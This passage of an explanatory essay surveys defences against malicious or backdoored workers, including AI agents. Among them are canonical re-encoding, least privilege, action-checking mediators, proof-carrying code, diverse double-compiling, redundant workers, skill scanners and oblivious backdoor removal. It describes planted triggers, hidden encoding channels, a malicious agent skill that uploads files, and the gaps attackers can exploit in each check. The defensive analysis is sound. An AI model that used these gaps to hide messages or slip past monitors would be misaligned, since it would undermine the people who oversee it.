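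This makes it hard to infer malice from a security hole. Suppose a malicious worker always leaves one, and an honest worker leaves one in two-thirds of its working programs, as in the best case in Wu's study. Finding a hole then multiplies the odds that the worker is malicious by only 1.5. A malicious worker can exploit this by planting a common mistake that looks accidental. Signs of concealment are much stronger evidence of malice. An honest programmer might forget to check a file name, but would have no reason to hide code in a damaged test file and have the build script extract it.

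## Which further checks catch malice, and what do they cost?

A delegator can protect itself against malice without proving it, either by limiting the ways the result can do harm or by spending resources on evidence that a re-run doesn't supply.

### Taking data instead of a program

The company could write most of the compressor itself and take only the byte-predicting model from the worker, in a format that holds nothing but numbers.

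Arithmetic coding, a standard method, would then use the predictions to produce a compressed file. Bytes with a higher predicted probability take fewer bits. The decompressor makes the same predictions from the bytes it has restored, so it can work out the next one. This works however bad the predictions are, as long as the compressor and decompressor make the same ones and never give a byte a probability of zero.

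A backdoor in the model can then do little damage. If the model predicts nonsense whenever it sees the marked identifier, that file takes up more space but still decompresses unchanged. The model is a list of numbers, so it can't open a network connection. And if the company's program resets the model before each file, a compressed manual depends only on the manual and on numbers that the worker fixed beforehand, so it can't contain encryption keys that the program read in another folder.

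In return, the company has to write and check the coding program, and the worker can't improve it. The rounding differences that spoil replays are also a problem here, because one different prediction on another machine could garble the rest of a file. To prevent this, the program would have to use whole-number arithmetic or a fixed order of operations, which may be slower.

### Allowing only one encoding

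If the company keeps the worker's whole compressor, it can still stop the leak through the published manuals. Before publication, a trusted program restores each manual, compares it with the original and compresses it again by a fixed rule, such as always referring to the nearest earlier copy. In "the cat, the dog, the bird", the third "the" would always refer to the second. An output that a fixed rule selects from all the valid ones is called canonical. Because each manual has only one permitted encoding, each file can carry $\log_2 1 = 0$ hidden bits, compared with 10 before. The rule must also fix details such as file names, dates and the order of files in an archive.

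But the trusted encoder alone now determines how the published files are compressed, so they don't benefit from the worker's compressor. If the worker's compressor shrinks the manuals to 3 GB and the trusted encoder shrinks them to 4 GB, the published files are 1 GB larger. The company can still use the worker's compressor for backups that nobody outside the company sees.

A compromise is to let the worker's program choose which passages to replace, and to rewrite only the references. This probably keeps most of the saving, but the choice of passages can still carry a message.

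Re-encoding keeps more of the worker's contribution when the company hired the worker for the content. If a worker translates the manuals, a trusted program can rebuild each file from its plain text, which removes hidden comments and odd spacing. The translator can still hide one bit of information in each choice between "big" and "large", and a rule that removed those choices would have to specify the translation itself.

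### Keeping the limits on after the test

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires, in use as well as in testing. The compressor needs to read one file and write another. If the company compresses each manual in a new environment that contains only that manual, the program cannot read the encryption keys or leak them.

If each environment takes half a second to start, starting one for each of two million files would take nearly 12 days on one machine, or about half a day on 24. The compressor also can't save space by exploiting similarities between files.

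The limits have to apply wherever the code runs. Confining the xz command-line tool would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which ran inside the login server. A library has all the rights of the program that loads it, and the login server had full control of the machine.

### Checking each action before it happens

Access limits don't stop a disk driver from writing to a legal but wrong address. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that the driver only suggest commands, while a small trusted program, the mediator, controls the disk. A write takes five steps:

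1. The operating system sends its request to the mediator, which keeps it and asks the driver for a plan.
2. The driver looks up the few facts it may see, such as which places in the disk's queue are free, and receives a token that it can use once.
3. The driver proposes a command and hands in the token.
4. The mediator compares the operation, address, length and source of the data with the original request. The driver may choose only the place in the queue, and only from the free ones.
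5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the disk's response.

If the driver's command has the wrong address, the mediator blocks it before it affects the disk. The mediator checks every command in real use, so it also catches a driver that behaved correctly until a trigger appeared. The mediator's specification describes only what a driver should do, so it stays the same when an AI system rewrites the driver.

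Hu and colleagues list six conditions for this to work. The mediator must be able to tell from a single command which operation it belongs to, see every fact the specification refers to, and group commands by operation. Every effect must pass through the mediator, its possible outcomes must be known in advance, and saving data permanently must be an explicit command.

Disk commands can meet these conditions, but a file system's individual block writes can't. The same write might be part of creating, deleting or corrupting a folder, and a mediator would have to rebuild much of the file system to tell which.

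The mediator also enforces the specification when it is mistaken. It can't force a driver to do its work, stop it from picking the worst permitted option, or prevent leaks through timing. The driver's one free choice can also leak information, since picking one of eight free places conveys three bits to anyone who can observe the queue.

Hu and colleagues have no measurements, but Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*. An AI model proposes several steps for controlling a household battery. A trusted program simulates them and accepts only those that stay within fixed limits. If it accepts none, a slower trusted solver chooses the next step.

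When the researchers carried out the models' proposals directly, two of six language models broke the limits in at least 98% of 50 runs, and the other four never did. With the check, none of the six broke them. Because the design lets nothing run without passing the check, this result mainly confirms that the researchers built the system correctly.

When the system accepted every safe step from a simple forecasting rule, its electricity plans cost on average 44.5% more than the solver's. Zhou and colleagues added a second check, which estimates later costs and rejects steps that are safe but wasteful. The excess fell to 0.6%, and the system still called the solver 60% less often than if it had used it for every step.

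In a larger problem, deciding which power plants to operate, a language model's proposals made the average run almost three times as fast as with the solver alone, but raised costs by 2.1%. An attacker who knew the whole system still couldn't break the limits, but the system rejected all of the attacker's proposals, so the time saving disappeared.

The method needs an exact checker and a trusted solver that can always supply a safe action, but many delegators hire a worker because they have no such solver.

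### Demanding a proof of safety

A delegator can also ask the worker to prove, before the program runs, that the program will stay within certain limits. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to do this without trusting the worker.

The delegator writes and publishes a safety policy, which defines the permitted operations and the conditions the program must meet when it starts, finishes or calls other code. The worker delivers the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The delegator's own software determines from the program exactly what the proof must establish. If an instruction reads from memory, for example, the proof must show that the program is allowed to read that address. A small trusted checker then confirms the proof.

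Tampering doesn't help the worker. If someone changes the program and the proof still checks, the changed program also obeys the policy.

The policy has to come from the delegator, because a worker could write one that permits anything. For the compressor, it might let the program read only the input file and write only to the output file, and forbid all other calls to the operating system. A valid proof would show that the program never sends data over the network, even on an input with a secret trigger. But this policy doesn't require files to come back unchanged, so the compressor that ruins marked files could still have a valid safety proof. The policy also permits any valid encoding, so it doesn't stop hidden messages.

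In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee used the method for network packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating-system kernel. Loading a filter and checking its proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further safety checks. They found that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

Hu and colleagues object that an AI system that keeps rewriting a driver would have to prove every version again. The proof also relies on a model of the hardware, and if that model is wrong, a harmful command can go through without warning. They expect proofs to help mainly by making a driver's proposals correct more often, while the mediator still checks each one.

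*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a system that uses Necula's division of labour but not his formal proofs. An AI agent repairs a broken data pipeline, a series of programs that turn raw tables into finished ones. The agent works on a separate branch of the company's data, and its programs have no internet access and can't reach the stored files directly. The owner of the data writes a verifier, a program that examines the branch and returns yes or no. The new tables go into production only if the verifier returns yes.

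In the demonstration, the agent had to fix a crash caused by two incompatible software libraries. Some models failed, but the production data was unharmed. Tagliabue and Greco present this as a proof of concept and give no success rates.

Their verifier is a test of the tables, so it has the same weaknesses as other tests. A repaired pipeline could produce correct tables today and wrong ones after a certain date. To catch this, the owner would have to run the verifier on every new set of tables. The system can restore an earlier version of the data, but it can't undo a decision someone has already made using the wrong figures.

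### Compiling with a second compiler

A safety proof covers the program that will run, but a reviewer often sees only its source code. Thompson's compiler inserts a backdoor that appears in no source code. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) shows how to detect such a backdoor in a suspect compiler $A$ with source code $S$, using a second compiler $T$ from a different maker.

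1. Compile $S$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$.
2. Compile $S$ with $T$, which gives a new compiler $B$.
3. Compile $S$ with $B$, which gives another compiler $C$.
4. Compare $C$ with $A$, byte by byte.

$B$'s code will differ from $A$'s, because $T$ translates source code in its own way. But if $A$ is a faithful translation of $S$, then $A$ and $B$ must behave alike and produce identical programs when they compile $S$, so $C$ equals $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor and $T$ doesn't insert it, then $B$ and $C$ don't contain it, so $C$ differs from $A$.

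$T$ can be slow, old or even malicious in other ways, as long as it doesn't plant the same backdoor when it compiles $S$. It must be able to compile $S$, which may take some work to arrange. The compiler that $S$ describes must give the same output every time, or a harmless detail such as the date could make the comparison fail. The computation takes three compilations. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from Wolfgang Goerigk's earlier work.

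A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless.

### Hiring several workers

Two workers who write the same program from a description will produce different code, so the delegator has to compare what the programs do. Writing several versions of a program used to take a lot of work, but AI has greatly reduced it. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a drawing program, for different languages and platforms, in an estimated 120 to 160 evening hours. All five follow one specification of about 23,000 lines.

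Many of the differences between versions came from gaps in that specification. For example, it didn't cover what happens to a colour's hue when a user drags the saturation to zero, which turns the colour grey. Two versions lost the hue, so a green came back as red when the user raised the saturation again, while two others kept it. Hickey added a rule for this case.

He reports that most such gaps appear once there is a second version, and that versions beyond the third add little. Testing them all by hand took the largest share of the remaining work. A delegator worried about a weak specification may therefore find a second version worthwhile even if both workers are honest.

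Protection against malice depends on the workers not sharing a fault or colluding. Suppose one worker in ten is malicious. If the delegator picks two unconnected workers, the chance that both are malicious is 1%. If both are AI agents built on the same language model, a backdoor in that model would make both malicious, so the chance is still 10%. Hickey acknowledges that his versions share a specification and the AI's training data. He also cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that independently written programs often failed in related ways.

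Comparing two versions in tests still won't find a secret trigger, but running both in real use can. For example, a bank could use loan models from two companies and have an employee decide whenever they disagree. An applicant who triggers a backdoor in one model would usually cause a disagreement, unless the other model would also approve the loan. If each model wrongly judges 5% of applications and their errors are independent, they disagree on $2\times0.05\times0.95=9.5\%$ of applications. The bank pays for two models and for staff to review almost one application in ten.

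Two honest compressors normally produce different compressed files, so comparing them won't reveal a message in the choice of encoding.

### Inspecting the result

Inspectors can read the result (static analysis) or run it and record what it does (dynamic analysis). In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the inspection of "skills", which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people install to teach an AI agent a task.

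One skill for editing PowerPoint files includes an instruction to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. An inspector has to consider the instruction and the script together, because the instruction looks routine and legitimate scripts also upload files. A detector called SCS translates the instructions into simple program steps, connects them to the scripts and traces where sensitive data goes.

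They tested it and seven other detectors on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. The table shows results for four of the eight detectors, averaged over five language models. The share of harmless skills flagged is calculated from the paper's accuracy and detection rates.

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95.2% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 18% |
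| SkillSpector | 88.2% | 51% |
| MASB | 36.1% | 19% |

Even the best detector would be laborious to use at these rates if malicious skills are rare. If ten in 1,000 skills were malicious, SCS would find nine or ten of them and also flag about 240 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 26 would be real.

SCS did better on ClawHub, a public collection of skills, where it flagged 2,473 of 66,157. Zhao and colleagues ran the flagged skills under observation, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed that 627 of them, about one in four, were malicious. The harmless skills in their benchmark were probably harder to judge than typical ones. The researchers reviewed only flagged skills, so nobody knows how many malicious ones SCS missed.

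Two publishers uploaded 88% of the confirmed skills, which suggests mass production more than careful concealment. A patient attacker could test their work against a public detector and revise it until the detector no longer flagged it.

In the benchmark, SCS used about 59,000 language-model tokens per skill, so the time people spend reviewing alarms may well cost more than the scanning. Reviewers can also miss things, as the developers in the 2013 study did.

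### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors are undetectable even in theory. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a delegator can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea is never to ask the suspect program the real question. Suppose a program should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and return the last two digits, but its maker has planted a wrong answer for 42. The delegator picks a random number $r$ and uses the identity

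$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r),$$

where the numbers wrap around after 99. If $r$ is 81, the first question is about $42+81=123$, which wraps around to 23. The program answers 61. The second question is about 81, and the answer is 67. The difference is $-6$, which wraps around to 94, the correct answer, since $7\times42=294$.

Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the maker can't make the program recognise questions about 42. The method fails only if one of the two questions is 42, which has a 2% chance. Repeating it three times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer cuts this to about 0.12%, but takes six questions instead of one. The same bound holds whichever number the maker chose. This technique is called random self-reduction because it reduces one particular question to random questions of the same kind.

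Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the technique with a program that adds numbers and fails on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the delegator picks a random $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks it to add the two answers. This corrects randomly scattered mistakes, but a malicious maker could corrupt every sum that begins with $x$, which would always include the delegator's first question. To guard against malice, the first two questions both have to look random.

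A similar problem affects randomised smoothing, a common defence that runs a model on many slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker who chose the input in advance can also corrupt the model's outputs for all similar inputs.

The technique also depends on a task with suitable structure. Multiplication by 7 obeys the identity above, but there is no known formula for working out whether a tax return is fraudulent from a model's verdicts on random other returns. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For some yes-or-no tasks, such as those a shallow decision tree can describe, they can produce a whole clean model. Their methods require no assumptions about the suspect model itself, only the ability to query it. The methods guarantee answers that are accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the model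 had a backdoor, which also leaves little room for hidden messages. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

The compressor shows why the structure is hard to find. Adding random bytes to a file would hide any trigger in it, but random data can't be compressed. The company can still randomize one field by replacing each file's 64-bit identifier with a random number before compression, storing the real one separately and restoring it after decompression. This takes eight extra bytes of storage per file and prevents the identifier from acting as a trigger, but doesn't reveal whether it was one. It also doesn't stop a trigger elsewhere in the file.

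### Letting the untrusted AI help check its own work

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a more general task. A person has a trusted source of answers, $g$, that takes a lot of resources to use. An untrusted AI offers a substitute, $f$, that takes far fewer. The two agree except perhaps on one disastrous input. The person may consult $g$ before using $f$. Once they start using $f$, they must flag the disastrous input when it arrives. If the AI was honest throughout, they may flag no more than 1% of inputs.

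The person asks $g$ about many random inputs and considers every function, within some limit on complexity, that fits all the answers. With enough answers, any such function must agree with $g$ on almost all inputs. The person then accepts $f$'s answer to a new input only if a large enough share of these functions give the same answer.

Nobody could count so many functions directly. The post assumes an AI with unlimited computing power that does the counting and proves its claims by answering a series of questions, which would almost certainly expose a false claim.

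The theorem assumes that the disastrous input is random, so it doesn't cover a trigger that an attacker chooses. The fitting functions disagree on a small share of inputs, and an attacker would pick one where many of them share $f$'s wrong answer. The post lists this as a weakness, along with the unrealistic computing power required and the need to consult the AI while using $f$.

The number of trusted answers needed is another obstacle. Suppose $g$ could be any function that takes a million bits to describe, and the person wants every function that fits the trusted answers to be wrong on less than 0.1% of inputs. By the standard calculation, the person needs about $10^6\times\ln 2\,/\,0.001$, or roughly 700 million, trusted answers.

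### Matching the checks to the gaps

The table compares these checks and includes the outside grader from earlier in the first row. "Forged score" means the worker's code fakes the test result. "Hidden choices" are messages the worker sends through its choice among correct outputs. Most of the checks don't help with a weak specification, because they enforce whatever the delegator wrote.

| Check | Forged score | Weak specification | Triggers | Side effects | Hidden choices |
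|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader outside the test environment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Data instead of code | Yes | No | Limits the damage | Yes, if the trusted program handles bad data safely | Mostly |
| One canonical output | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the encoding but not the content |
| Least privilege in use | No | No | Limits the damage | Yes, beyond the access granted | Yes, if the program never sees the secret |
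| Checking each action first | No | No | Yes, if the harm breaks the specification | Yes, if the specification covers them | No |
| Safety proof | No | No | Yes, if the harm breaks the policy | Yes, if the policy covers them | Only if the policy covers secrecy |
| Diverse double-compiling | No | No | Only those missing from the source | Only those missing from the source | No |
| Several independent workers | No | Finds some gaps | Yes, if all versions run in real use | No | No |
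| Inspection | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
| Removal without detection | No | No | Yes, for tasks with the right structure | No | Mostly |
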